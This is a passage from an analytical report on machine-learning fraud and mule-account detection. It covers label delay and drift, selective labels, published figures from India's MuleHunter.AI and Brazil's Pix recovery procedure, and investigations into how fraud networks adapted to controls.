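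The team instead trained one random forest on the findings and another on the late labels, then averaged their fraud probabilities. On data from September 2013 to January 2014, this raised precision among the 100 daily alerts to 70%, from 56% for the pooled model. On the larger 2014–15 data, the 2017 study found a rise from 61% to 77%.

Only part of this gain comes from coping with drift. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested an ideal model trained on the true label of every payment in the past week, which no bank could know. Its precision on the 2014–15 data was 63%, compared with 57% for a model whose labels arrived a week late. The ideal model still did worse than the two separate models. The researchers attribute this to the investigators' cases, which resemble the risky payments that the model has to rank.

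They also trained a model once and never updated it. The table shows how many fraudulent cards each model found per 100 checked, with late labels arriving after 15 days.

| Model | 2013–14 data | 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 20 | 23 |
| Retrained daily on late labels | 24 | 24 |
| Retrained daily on late labels and findings, pooled | 25 | 25 |
| Ideal model with every recent label | 27 | 31 |
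| Separate models for findings and late labels | 38 | 38 |

The model that the team never updated came last in both periods, though one sentence in the paper puts it ahead, apparently by mistake. But daily retraining on late labels found only one to four more fraudulent cards per 100 checks. Either fraud changed slowly, or the labels arrived too late for retraining to capture the changes. Using separate models produced much larger gains.

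Precision also rose and fell with the amount of fraud. All the models peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and did badly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. In the 2013 data, performance dropped in December, which the researchers attributed to cardholders' habits before Christmas. They did not test this explanation, but a model can do worse because honest customers change how they spend.

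The 2015 study joined a month of data from 2013 to a month from 2014 to create a sudden change on a known date. The models ran through both months without a break and were retrained daily.

| Months joined | Pooled model, precision before and after | Separate models, precision before and after |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, August 2014 | 33%, 57% | 60%, 71% |
| October 2013, September 2014 | 76%, 39% | 79%, 59% |
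| November 2013, August 2014 | 64%, 55% | 77%, 68% |

Precision fell in two cases and rose in the other. The 2014 data contained more fraud, an average of 380 cases a day compared with 304, which may have helped raise precision. A change in the data therefore does not always lower a detector's precision, and an operator that watches only precision could miss the change.

### Newer payments and mule accounts

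More recent measurements cover shorter periods. Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of payments at Coinbase through two boosted-tree models, one fixed and one retrained periodically. Each blocked 5% of payments. Retraining raised recall by 4.1 percentage points and precision by 4.2. Coinbase does not publish the absolute figures, and the researchers kept all confirmed frauds but only some legitimate payments, so the results do not show how the models would perform on all of Coinbase's traffic.

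The number of frauds ranged from 38 to 90 a week until the eighth week, when it jumped to 235. A single coordinated attack with small payments accounted for 206 of them. The retrained model caught 9.2 percentage points more of this attack than the fixed one, but both missed much of it. The test used a two-week delay for labels, so no model could have learned from the attack before the nine weeks ended.

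The retrained model also missed about two more of the 55 most valuable frauds than the fixed model did. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 percentage points more of the attack than the fixed model, without having seen a labelled example. Unusual behaviour for a given customer may therefore remain a useful warning sign for longer than the typical features of last month's frauds, though one attack is thin evidence.

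The OCBC study comes closest to a drift test for mule accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four weeks in December, using training data that began in January 2025 and ended eight weeks before each test week. Precision averaged 91%, and recall on analyst-reviewed cases was 82%. This suggests the model did not go out of date within two months, but some of the labels come from police seizure orders, which can be late, and four weeks is too short to show a trend.

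The released Indian data cover five years, enough for a much longer test, but Ahmad and Deodhar split the accounts at random rather than by date. Nahimana and Gaba expect mobile-money use in Rwanda to change with harvests, remittance seasons and public holidays, but they had only simulated payments to test this on.

### How blocking hides fraud from the next model

The European card model scored payments that had already gone through, so investigators could ask about them. They can't get the same information about payments that a model refuses, which creates the selective labels problem.

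Suppose fraudsters make 100 payments a month by an old method, and 1,000 honest payments look similar. The model blocks 80 of the frauds and 100 of the honest payments, and the bank never learns which of these 180 were fraudulent. The victims of the other 20 frauds complain. The real fraud rate in this group is 100 out of 1,100, or 9%, but the bank's records show 20 frauds in 920 payments, or 2%. If the bank retrains the model on these records and blocks payments only in groups with a fraud rate above 5%, the model will stop blocking the old method.

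| Month | Frauds attempted | Blocked | Reported by victims | Fraud rate in the records | The next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% | Stops blocking |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9% | Blocks again |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% | Stops blocking |

Recall swings between 80% and zero even though the fraudsters do the same thing every month. An operator could easily mistake this for a network learning to evade the model and then growing careless. Banks that train on many months of data would see smaller swings.

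A common alternative, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), is to count every blocked payment as fraud. In the example, the records would then label 200 payments as fraud, 100 of them honest, and the apparent fraud rate would be 18%. The model would still block the old fraud method, but it would also be trained on its own mistakes and keep refusing honest customers who pay in the same way.

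### What the remedies cost

A bank could let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. In the example, that is nine payments a month, on average four frauds and five honest ones. Each represents 20 blocked payments, so the bank would estimate 80 blocked frauds, add the 20 that victims reported, and get the correct total of 100. This would add an average of four victims a month, whose money an instant payment system can rarely recover. The bank could reimburse them and count the expense as a cost of collecting the data. The estimate would also be unreliable because the sample is small. By chance, the nine payments could include one fraud or eight, which would put the estimate at 40 or 180.

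*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses lowering the cost of sampling by approving mainly payments where the expected loss is small or the model's prediction is uncertain. This limits the bank's losses, but the bank would learn little about large payments that the model blocks with high confidence. A network might also notice that small suspicious payments sometimes get through.

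Staff checks can include some random selection too. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, warns that checking only the most suspicious cases can give a model the wrong picture of fraud. It proposes choosing cases at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that a claim with a 30% score is three times as likely to be checked as one with a 10% score. The study notes that comparing strategies on real data would be hard because it requires a sample of claims that were chosen at random and investigated.

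Checking payments that are unlikely to be fraudulent leaves investigators less time for likely fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes fully random checking as impractical for any live system, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. In scams where the victim approves the payment, phoning the victim may give the wrong answer, since they may still believe the scammer's story.

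Weighting needs no extra checks. It gives more influence to cases that had a small chance of entering the training data, to make up for similar cases that are missing. In the 2017 study, it made the model trained on investigators' findings worse, cutting precision from 73% to 68% on the later data and from 73% to 59% on the earlier data. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so they received the lowest weights, even though the model most needed to recognise them. Weighting did work when the researchers drew the training cases at random from payments above €500, where selection did not depend on fraud. Weighting cannot make up for a type of payment that the bank always blocks, because the records contain no such cases.

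Separate models for findings and late labels produced the largest gains in the card data, but they depend on a steady supply of investigations. A bank has to maintain both because the model trained only on findings ranked ordinary payments worse than the model trained on late labels (AUC 0.87 versus 0.94). Checking more cards helps, but with diminishing returns. Tripling the daily checks from 100 to 300 cards raised the share of findable fraudulent cards that the separate models caught from 40% to 48%.

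### Did the criminals respond to the model?

Ashoka University states on its mule detection project page that mules "keep evolving their behaviour to avoid detection", but offers no measurement of this. Similar claims are common in the introductions to fraud studies. They may well be true, but a fall in a model's performance cannot establish them, because changes in honest customers' behaviour, new scams and missing labels can also cause one.

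Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that the usual definition of concept drift covers any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, without distinguishing which part of the underlying process has changed. He instead sorts drift by cause, including changes in outside influences and in the process that produces the labels. Brazil's introduction of complaints through banking apps would be a change in how labels are produced.

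Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm without identifying the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector for changes caused by a model's own predictions, which the theory of performative prediction describes. The researchers tested it on generated data and on three data sets to which they had added such changes. The tests show that the detector can find such changes when they are present, but not that they occur in live payment systems.

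A break in fraud methods just after a new model goes live would be better evidence of adaptation. The break should appear in features that the new model relies on, and not in honest payments. For example, if a bank begins to review transfers above 1,000, many frauds might start to arrive at 950. One such break could be a coincidence, particularly if the bank released the model because fraud was already changing. Breaks after each of several releases would be more convincing if the release dates were fixed in advance.

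When banks adopt a fraud control at different times, as with Britain's name checks, those that have not yet adopted it provide a comparison group. Suppose some banks adopt a classifier that freezes accounts that forward money within minutes of receiving it. In the invented figures below, victims' complaints reveal 100 mule accounts a month in each group of banks.

| Banks | Fast-forwarding mules, before and after | Slower mules, before and after |
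|---|---|---|
| Adopted the classifier | 80, 20 | 20, 45 |
| Had not yet adopted it | 80, 110 | 20, 22 |

The rise in slower mules from 20 to 45 is better evidence of adaptation than the drop in fast mules from 80 to 20, because the classifier may have closed the missing fast accounts before any victim paid into them. Closing fast accounts would increase the share of slow ones but not their number, and the banks without the classifier saw almost no increase in slow mules. The 30 extra fast mules at those banks suggest that some networks moved instead of changing their methods. A researcher who looked only at percentages would confuse the removal of fast mules with the networks' response to the classifier.

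The comparison uses complaints because a new classifier also changes which mules the bank discovers. It would still be misleading if the first banks to adopt the classifier did so because they had the worst fraud, or if they changed their identity checks at the same time. The comparison is impossible if a central bank releases one model to every bank on the same day. The central bank could stagger the release in random order, but customers of the last banks would go longer without protection, and fraud networks could move to those banks in the meantime.

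Randomly assigning accounts within one bank to the old or new model would avoid differences between banks, but it might hide adaptation. A network could not tell which of its accounts the new model was scoring, so it might change its behaviour in all of them, making the two groups look alike.

An operator could also run a second model in the background that scores every payment but never affects a decision, so fraudsters get no feedback from it. If the live model's recall fell much faster than the background model's, the cause would more likely be fraudsters adapting than a general change in payments. The difference would be smaller if the two models relied on the same features, since changes that evade one would often evade the other. The operator would also need to let through some payments that the live model would normally block, because otherwise it could not calculate either model's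 recall.

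## Published figures from systems in use

Separating adaptation from ordinary drift requires records that only banks and payment operators hold. Operators mostly publish simpler figures on how many banks use a system, how many accounts it has flagged, and how much money banks have stopped. India and Brazil are the best documented, but they report on different stages of a fraud. Indian officials give totals for mule accounts and refused payments, while Brazil's central bank publishes what happens to the money after a victim complains.

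### MuleHunter.AI since its launch

Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the Reserve Bank of India, announced MuleHunter.AI on 6 December 2024, saying it would help banks deal with mule accounts faster and so reduce digital fraud (Keshri, *RBI develops AI tool to detect mule accounts, digital frauds*). According to MediaNama (2025), the developers studied 19 kinds of behaviour associated with mule accounts, and the model uses transaction records and account details. The developers had already piloted it with two large public sector banks. Inc42's *RBI Rolls Out AI To Detect Mule Accounts* calls the results promising but gives no figures.

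The best-documented figures are for adoption. On 1 August 2025 a central bank official named five banks using MuleHunter AI and said that at least 15 more were preparing to, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI’s fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach*. MediaNama later reported that 15 banks were already using it in August, apparently confusing the two groups. By 10 December the number had reached 23, a figure MediaNama obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The Reserve Bank of India counted 26 banks on 31 March 2026, with four more to follow. A month later, the finance ministry's senior official for financial services was still urging banks to adopt the tool, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026).

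The number of banks does not show how many accounts the model scores. Of the first five, Canara Bank and Punjab National Bank are among the country's largest, while AU Small Finance Bank is far smaller.

Far fewer figures are available for the accounts the tool has caught. In November 2025 Das's successor, Sanjay Malhotra, said nearly 20 banks had adopted it and that it had a good success rate, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor*. When MediaNama asked how many mule accounts the model had identified, the central bank refused to give a number, saying that it held the information in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm competitive interests.

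In March 2026, a member of parliament asked how many mule accounts the authorities had identified and frozen in three years, by bank and by state. The finance ministry's reply, which TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026) reproduces, described MuleHunter.AI and gave the number of banks using it, but omitted the number of accounts identified or frozen.

Evidence on accuracy is weaker still. The Innovation Hub promises better predictions than fixed rules but gives no figure on its project page. C4S Courses, a coaching site, credits the model with "90% true positives", against 80% false positives for older systems. The site defines neither percentage, and the two probably measure different things. The 80% looks like a share of alerts, which would mean older systems had a precision of 20%. The 90% could be precision, in which case the model might still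 miss most mules, or recall, in which case it might flag many honest customers.

### The police registry and its totals

Most of the large figures in Indian news reports come from a different system, the Suspect Registry, which the home ministry's cybercrime centre opened with banks in September 2024. It holds identifiers of suspects that banks have reported, and "Layer 1" mule accounts, which are the first accounts to receive victims' money. Participating banks check payments against these lists and can decline them. The registry is a lookup rather than a classifier, but the centre agreed in May 2026 to supply its data to MuleHunter.AI.

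Officials quote running totals, so reports that seem to disagree mostly refer to different dates. Tech Observer's *Online Suspect Registry flags 6 lakh fraudulent transactions, saves ₹1,800 crore* covers the registry's first three months. The later totals come from ministers' replies to parliament, as reported in Agrawal's *Suspect Registry Flagged 2 Million Mule Accounts* (ThePrint, 2025), NewsDrum's *Rs 8,189 crore saved from cyber criminals between 2021 and 2025*, News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) and NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*. The table converts lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million) into millions and billions.

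| Date | Suspect identifiers | First-layer mule accounts | Payments declined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months (to December 2024) | – | – | Rs 18 billion | Tech Observer |
| 26 March 2025 | over 0.8 million | over 2 million | Rs 29 billion | Agrawal |
| 9 December 2025 | 1.84 million | 2.47 million | Rs 80 billion | ThePrint |
| 31 December 2025 | 2.17 million | 2.65 million | Rs 91 billion | NewsDrum |
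| 31 January 2026 | over 2.3 million | 2.74 million | Rs 95 billion | News On AIR |
| 30 June 2026 | 3.05 million | 3.21 million | Rs 257 billion | NDTV |

Tech Observer reported that the registry tracked 1.4 million cybercriminals after three months, but in March 2025 the minister reported only about 800,000 suspects. The earlier figure came from an unnamed ministry source and may have included other kinds of entry.

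The value of declined payments grew by about Rs 4.6 billion in January 2026, then by an average of Rs 32 billion a month over the next five months. The jump in the last row is therefore not explained by the longer period it covers, since the monthly rate rose sevenfold. The list of mule accounts grew at almost the same pace, by about 94,000 a month compared with 89,000 in January. More banks may have started checking payments against the registry, or officials may have changed what they count.

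The new pace is also higher than the total fraud that victims report. The Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* puts reported losses at Rs 225 billion for that year, or about Rs 19 billion a month. Banks may now stop far more fraud than gets through, but repeated attempts and honest payments could also inflate the blocked total.

Suppose a fraudster persuades a victim to send Rs 50,000. The bank declines the payment because the receiving account is on the list, so the fraudster supplies a second account, which is also on the list, and then a third, which is not. If the total includes every declined attempt, it rises by Rs 100,000, even though the victim still loses Rs 50,000.

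In June 2024, The Free Press Journal (2024) cited a home ministry estimate of 500,000 mule accounts in the whole banking system. Two years later, the registry listed more than six times as many. The estimate may have been far too low, but the registry is a running total that may include closed accounts and people who received stolen money without taking part in the fraud.

### Three other Indian totals

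Ministers also report money "saved" through the complaint system, which alerts banks once a victim has reported a fraud. NDTV gives a total of Rs 112 billion from 2021 to June 2026. Banks held this money after it had left the victim's account, whereas the registry's total covers payments that never went through.

The complaint figures suggest that Indian banks held roughly a fifth of the losses reported in 2025. *Digital Financial Fraud Prevention and Regulatory Measures* (2025), from India's Ministry of Finance, put the total held at Rs 44 billion in March 2025, and NewsDrum reported Rs 82 billion at the end of that year, a pace of about Rs 48 billion a year. India's share is more than twice Brazil's 9%, but Brazil counts money returned to victims and India counts money that banks held. Asked about refunds in August 2026, the Reserve Bank of India replied that it kept no figures on amounts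 frozen, recovered or returned to victims, according to TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026).

A third total comes from India's telecom department, which rates how likely a mobile number is to be involved in fraud and gives the rating to banks and payment apps. Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* reports that the amount saved grew from Rs 1.4 billion in August 2025 to Rs 50 billion a year later. Adding this total to the registry's could count a declined payment twice if the payee's account and phone number were both on a list.

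Banks' own fraud reports show the opposite trend. According to the same reply of August 2026, frauds involving cards and internet banking fell from 293,239 in the financial year 2023–24 to 144,855 the next year and 5,997 in 2025–26. Most of the fall probably comes from a change in which cases banks report as fraud. Banks valued the 5,997 cases at Rs 0.36 billion, less than a six-hundredth of what victims reported to the police in 2025. The last drop coincided with the spread of MuleHunter.AI, but the number had already halved before more than a handful of banks used the model.

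### The planned score for each payment

India is also building the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, which has its own list, the Smart Registry. Banks report suspicious transactions to the list and can check whether someone who wants to open an account is on it. The Reserve Bank of India says it started in August 2025 and had seven banks in the pilot on 31 March 2026. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reports that in June K. Satyanarayana Raju, the head of the company set up to run the platform, said six banks had connected. One of the seven may have joined the pilot without yet connecting its systems.

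The second phase would rate both the payer and the payee of each digital payment as low, medium or high risk. Raju said a bank could let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one, and check a high-risk one further, such as by asking the payee for documents. Each bank's board would decide how much risk to accept. Raju said that testing was over and that the company was acquiring the technology. The central bank expected to finish this phase in the financial year ending March 2027.

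The delay could give fraud networks more information than an approval or refusal. A network could send small payments between its own accounts, time them, and learn which accounts the system rated medium risk. Banks could make this harder by varying the delay or by also delaying some low-risk payments, which would inconvenience honest customers.

UPI carried about 242 billion payments in 2025–26. If the score wrongly rated even one payment in 100,000 as high risk, banks would have about 2.4 million honest payments a year to check. UPI's operator already gives banks a machine-learning tool that raises alerts and declines payments, according to India's Ministry of Finance, so the new score would add to existing controls.

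The central bank plans to explore linking the Smart Registry to MuleHunter.AI, and an agreement already allows MuleHunter.AI to use the police registry's data. If a bank enters an account in a registry because the model flagged it, and the model is later trained on that registry, the two will agree even if no one has confirmed that the account was a mule.

### What Brazil's recovery figures measure

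Brazil's central bank has published monthly figures on MED complaints since January 2022. They include the number and value of payments that victims contested and that providers accepted as fraud, and what happened to the money in accepted cases. In 2025 victims contested about three in every 10,000 Pix payments, and providers accepted about one complaint in five. At Pix's monthly volume, that is about 330,000 accepted cases a month, averaging R$1,975 each and totalling about R$660 million. The table uses the percentages that Zeimarani and colleagues took from the series, and its last row is the remainder.

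| Outcome in 2025 | Share of accepted value | Approximate amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to victims | 9.0% | R$59 million |
| Not returned because the account lacked the money | 52.3% | R$344 million |
| Still missing after a partial return | 29.8% | R$196 million |
| Account closed, or another reason | 8.9% | R$59 million |

These figures are more clearly defined than India's "saved" totals, and they count money that reached victims. But the 9% is a share of accepted complaints, and the providers decide which complaints to accept. If they had instead rejected half of these complaints by value, all involving accounts that were already empty, the recovery rate would double to 18% without victims getting any more money back.

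The recovery rate is also a poor measure of how well fraud classifiers work, because it excludes payments that providers block before settlement. In an invented example, R$100 million a month reaches mule accounts and banks return R$9 million. A new classifier then stops R$40 million before settlement, including many payments to mules who moved money slowly enough for banks to recover it. Banks return R$3 million of the remaining R$60 million. The recovery rate falls from 9% to 5%, even though victims' monthly losses fall from R$91 million to R$57 million.

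### Following money beyond the first account

Brazil changed several parts of the recovery procedure within a few months, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. The main changes were:

| | 2025 | 2 February–10 May 2026 | From 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the payer's provider has to open a complaint | 30 minutes in 95% of cases | 5 minutes in 99% of cases, through the payment app | Unchanged |
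| When the payee's provider blocks the money | After analysis, within 24 hours in 95% of cases | As soon as it receives the notice | Unchanged |
| Accounts it can reach | The first account | The first account | The first account and accounts that received money from it |
| How money comes back | Under the older deadlines | Within 6 hours in 99% of cases | Within 6 hours, account by account along the path |

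These periods overlap. Complaints through the app became compulsory in October 2025, and providers could adopt the new procedure from late November, but the central bank did not enforce it until 11 May 2026. The figures for February to April therefore mix the old and new procedures in unknown proportions. Since July, later deposits into a blocked account have also had to go towards the victim's claim until the case closes.

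Tracing is the change most likely to affect how fraud networks work. Under the old procedure, a network that emptied the first account within minutes was safe from the MED, however long the money then stayed in other accounts. It now has to keep the money moving or take it out of Pix. The central bank has not published how many transfers it traces, which may make it harder for networks to find a safe place for the money.

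Zeimarani and colleagues had no official results on tracing. Their paper refers to a rule of 18 September 2026, but the MED series they used still ended in April, eleven days before tracing began. Comparing late 2026 with 2025 would also mix the effect of tracing with any gains from quicker complaints and immediate blocking, which came into use earlier.

The gradual start allows a better test. Because tracing at first covered only a minority of cases, the central bank could compare recovery in traced and untraced cases from the same weeks. The comparison would be fair if the bank had chosen which cases to trace at random, but not if it had started with large losses or with the providers whose systems were ready first.

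### Systems in other countries

Malaysia's National Fraud Portal and Thailand's Central Fraud Registry help banks follow reported money from one account to the next, much as the MED now does. Totals of accounts frozen or money held by such systems have the same limitations as India's, because they depend on how many victims complain and how quickly, and they leave out money that had already gone.

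EBA Clearing leaves decisions to the members that use its fraud-pattern service, so it can measure the service's accuracy only if they report the outcomes. The digital euro is still a plan, so there are no figures from live payments for its fraud component. Detection rates from trials with past data would not show how fraudsters respond to the component.

Comparing results between countries is even harder. The PIE task force calls for universally accepted definitions of fraud and notes that checks before payment are at an early stage and often produce false positives and false negatives. Stolen money is also hard to trace across borders, because banks cannot easily share data with banks abroad. In Europe, cross-border payments accounted for 71% of card fraud in 2023. A country's domestic fraud figures could improve simply because networks had moved the receiving accounts abroad.

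### A count can rise while detection gets worse

The number of flagged accounts can increase because a network has adapted successfully. Suppose a network uses 10 mule accounts a month and the model flags eight of them. The network then spreads the same money over 40 accounts, with fewer transfers through each, and the model flags 16. Flagged accounts have doubled, but recall has fallen from 80% to 40%. If each account handles an equal share, 60% of the money now passes through accounts the model misses, up from 20%.

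Even an exact monthly count would be compatible with very different levels of performance. In this invented example, the model flags 20,000 accounts a month in every row:

| Mule accounts in use | Flagged accounts that are mules | Honest customers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 72% |
| 200,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 9% |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25% | 20% |

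The police registry added about 89,000 first-layer accounts in January 2026, which gives a rough idea of scale. If a model had flagged 20,000 of them, it would have found about 22%. But the registry also covers banks that do not use MuleHunter.AI, and the model may find mules further down the chain. The number of accounts that are both in the registry and flagged by the model would be more useful than either total.

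Displacement can also raise the count. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reported in 2026 that more of the money stolen from Indian customers was going to mule accounts inside India rather than in Southeast Asia, as it had before. It attributed the move to raids on scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos (ANI, *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money*, 2026). If BioCatch is right, the registry would have grown even if Indian banks had become no better at finding mules. BioCatch relies on its own customers' data and has a commercial interest in the problem, but it has no obvious reason to invent a change of location.

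### What happened to flagged accounts in one district

Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires following up flagged accounts. Police in Durg, a district in central India, have been doing this for 3,162 suspected mule accounts, according to case records obtained by Singh (2026) in *Durg’s cybercrime underbelly 3,162 accounts flagged, funds held still unquantified*. The police were still waiting for bank information on 876 accounts. They had examined the other 2,286 and linked 1,668 of them, or 73%, to criminal cases. The remaining 618 included accounts of complainants, their acquaintances and traders. The police cleared some of these accounts after the holders produced records that explained the transactions.

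The share linked to criminal cases could end up between 53% and 80% of the full list, depending on the 876 accounts still outstanding. Even the final share would not measure precision, because a link to a criminal case is not a conviction, and an account in such a case might belong to an honest trader who accepted stolen money as payment. The result also does not measure the accuracy of MuleHunter.AI, because the police drew up the list themselves, based on many complaints. It does show that a district police force can produce the kind of figure that the central bank has not released for the whole country.

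The Durg records are much less complete on money. They list zero accounts frozen in the criminal cases, because banks had already restricted accounts in response to complaints. The police could not say how many accounts the banks had restricted or how much money those accounts held, and the district had no overall figure for money returned to victims. The cases involved about Rs 154 million in disputed payments, but without that figure the share recovered is unknown, even where the police know most of the accounts.

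### Figures that would settle the question

Banks, police and central banks already hold much of the data for better measures:

| Figure now available | A more informative figure |
|---|---|
| Number of banks that use the model | Share of all bank accounts that it scores |
| Number of accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that banks confirmed as mules, cleared, or had not decided on after six months |
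| Number of mule accounts in a registry | Share of those accounts that the model had flagged before the first victim's money arrived |
| Value of payments declined | Number of victims affected, and how many lost money to the same fraud within the next week |
| Share of accepted losses returned | Amount returned at each step of the chain, for traced and untraced cases |

The share of registry accounts that the model had flagged in advance would be the closest available measure of recall. An operator could calculate it every month and look for drops soon after a new model version is introduced, which would be a sign of adaptation. This measure would still miss mules whose victims never complain. Random checks on low-scoring accounts are the only direct way to find those.

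India also has a comparison group, because banks adopted MuleHunter.AI at different times. The home ministry could count first-layer mule accounts per million customers at each bank before and after the bank adopted the model, and compare those rates with the rates at banks of similar size that adopted it later. Rising numbers at the later adopters would suggest that networks had moved there. The comparison group shrinks as more banks adopt the model, and since May 2026 the registry's data may also have been changing what the model learns.

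If results were published bank by bank, fraud networks could open accounts at the banks where the model misses the most mules. The central bank's concern about competitive harm also applies mainly to named banks. Publishing national precision and recall figures, or figures for unnamed banks a year late, would largely avoid both problems.

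## What investigations show about how fraud networks adapt

Unlike totals of flagged accounts, case files sometimes show why a fraud network changed its methods, because investigators read the network's messages, question its members and follow its money. To show that a network adapted to a new control, a case needs dates for both the control and the change in the network's behaviour, and most published cases lack one of them. They reveal more about the kind of control the network faced, which might be a classifier, a fixed rule such as an identity check, or the police.

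### Brazil: forwarding within minutes

In October 2025, Banco Central do Brasil used a real fraud to show payment providers why it was extending the MED, Pix's mechanism for returning stolen funds. The network had moved R$863,000 through four hops in under five hours, emptying its first accounts within minutes. At the time, the MED reached only the first account in a chain.

The 2025 deadlines don't fit well with the idea that the speed was a response to the MED. The payee's provider could take a day to block the money after a complaint, so a network that only wanted to escape the MED had little reason to move so fast.

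Precautionary freezes, which do not depend on a complaint, are a better explanation. Zeimarani and colleagues report central bank figures for 2025 in which these freezes account for about 18% of value, compared with 9% for the MED, although the two percentages have different bases. Providers may rely on a classifier to decide which credits to freeze, so the network may have been trying to move money before a classifier flagged it. But nobody has published evidence of what the network was trying to avoid, and launderers also move money quickly to hide where it came from.

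Fraud networks were using many accounts before this case. In September 2022, a security working group at Banco Central do Brasil was already proposing to trace money through several layers of accounts, with the layers to be added in stages over about nine months. A subgroup took up the high-level design in June 2024, development of the rules and technology began in January 2025, and the central bank began enforcing the new procedure in May 2026. The case therefore shows a network taking advantage of a known limit in a rule, but it does not show that the network added layers because of that limit.

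One published statistic did change in a way consistent with adaptation. Since 30 September 2025, a provider that marks its own customer as a fraudster, or accepts another provider's report against the customer, must refuse all that customer's Pix payments except refunds. In the data that Zeimarani and colleagues used, each first-layer mule account received an average of 3.32 victims' payments a month from January to September 2025, and 3.19 over the whole year. If every month counts equally, the average for October to December was about 2.8.

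Networks may have begun to spread victims over more accounts, but the new rule would also lower the figure directly by putting accounts out of use sooner. The switch in October to complaints through banking apps also changed which cases providers saw.

### Vietnam: from personal accounts to company accounts

Vietnam has the clearest published example of fraud networks responding to a new control. In July 2024 the central bank began requiring a biometric check, such as a face scan, for individuals' electronic transfers above set amounts. One aim was to stop people from renting, lending or selling their accounts, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam. Someone who had bought an account would normally fail the face scan, because it is matched to the account's owner.

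The rule did not cover companies. By late November, a deputy director of the central bank's payment department said fraudsters had shifted to accounts in the names of fake or inactive businesses, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Mandatory biometric verifications to be expanded* (2024). In response, the central bank planned biometric checks on companies' legal representatives. In September 2025, the authorities were still tightening the rules to stop the shift, Tuoi Tre News (2025) reported. In January 2026, the State Bank of Vietnam announced a circular that defined new company customers as a high-risk group needing stronger checks. The central bank took more than a year to close a gap that fraudsters had exploited within five months.

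This was a reaction to a fixed rule, and anyone could read the rule to see which accounts it covered. The officials gave no figures for the shift, so company accounts may make up a larger share of mule accounts only because the rule put many personal ones out of use. If networks did move to company accounts, classifiers would have more trouble detecting mule accounts, since large and frequent transfers are normal for a business.

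Other criminals targeted the biometric check. Almost as soon as the rule took effect, callers posing as bank staff offered to guide customers through the new procedure, according to the regional newspaper Báo Nghệ An. The central bank has since warned that criminals are collecting people's biometric data to open accounts in their names, Index.vn reports.

Vietnam's central bank has also piloted a system that warns customers when a transfer shows signs of fraud, which is closer to a classifier than the biometric rule is. By early September 2025, the system had warned nearly 300,000 customers and halted transfers worth about 1.5 trillion dong, according to Tuoi Tre News. The officials quoted in these reports describe how fraudsters responded to the biometric rule, but they don't describe any response to the warning system.

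Europe went through a similar sequence with two-factor authentication, which requires customers to confirm a login or payment in a second way, such as with a code. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, calls the prominence of phishing "a direct adaptation" to this requirement. Phishing is older than the requirement, so the claim can only be about how common it has become. A customer who hands over a code gives the thief valid credentials, and the bank's model then has to detect the fraud from the payment or the device. Europol also reports that fraudsters abuse the quick account opening offered by app-based banks.

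### Hyderabad: from account holders to bank staff

Police in Hyderabad, in southern India, identified 350 bank accounts linked to about 850 fraud cases and nearly Rs 1.5 billion in transactions, according to The News Minute (2026). In February 2026 they arrested 117 people across 16 states in Operation Octopus. In April they arrested another 52, of whom 32 worked for banks, 15 held mule accounts and five were middlemen who supplied accounts. They also seized 21 shell company stamps, which suggests that the suspects used company accounts.

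ETV Bharat reports that police allege bank staff opened mule accounts without proper identity checks. If so, the suspects were evading a rule about opening accounts rather than a classifier.

The order of the two operations is weak evidence of adaptation. The police targeted bank staff second because they were following up on the first operation's findings, and the staff may have been involved from the start. An earlier operation under a previous commissioner had led to the arrest of four bank officials, according to The Assam Tribune's *Hyderabad police nab 52 cyber fraudsters including four bank officials*, so recruiting insiders was not a new response to the February 2026 arrests.

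An insider could also weaken a classifier. An employee who helps check accounts with high mule scores could clear a mule account. The bank might then report the account as legitimate, and the next version of the model would learn from the mistake. None of the reports accuses the arrested staff of this. Two of the staff worked for AU Small Finance Bank, one of the first five users of MuleHunter.AI, but the reports do not say when the accounts were opened or whether the model had scored them.

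### Speed and rented accounts in Indian cases

Cases that India submitted to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, an intergovernmental body, give more detailed accounts of Indian networks. The table shows three of these cases, which Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues (2026) summarise for the group in *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking*.

| Network | Size | Time before the money moved on | How it came to light |
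|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, 2024 | 312 accounts, Rs 128 million | 10–20 minutes | A regional bank reported unusual volumes in new rural accounts, some of which victims had also named |
| Based around Gurugram, near Delhi | Nine states, Rs 110 million | 10–130 minutes | Complaints in different cases named the same accounts |
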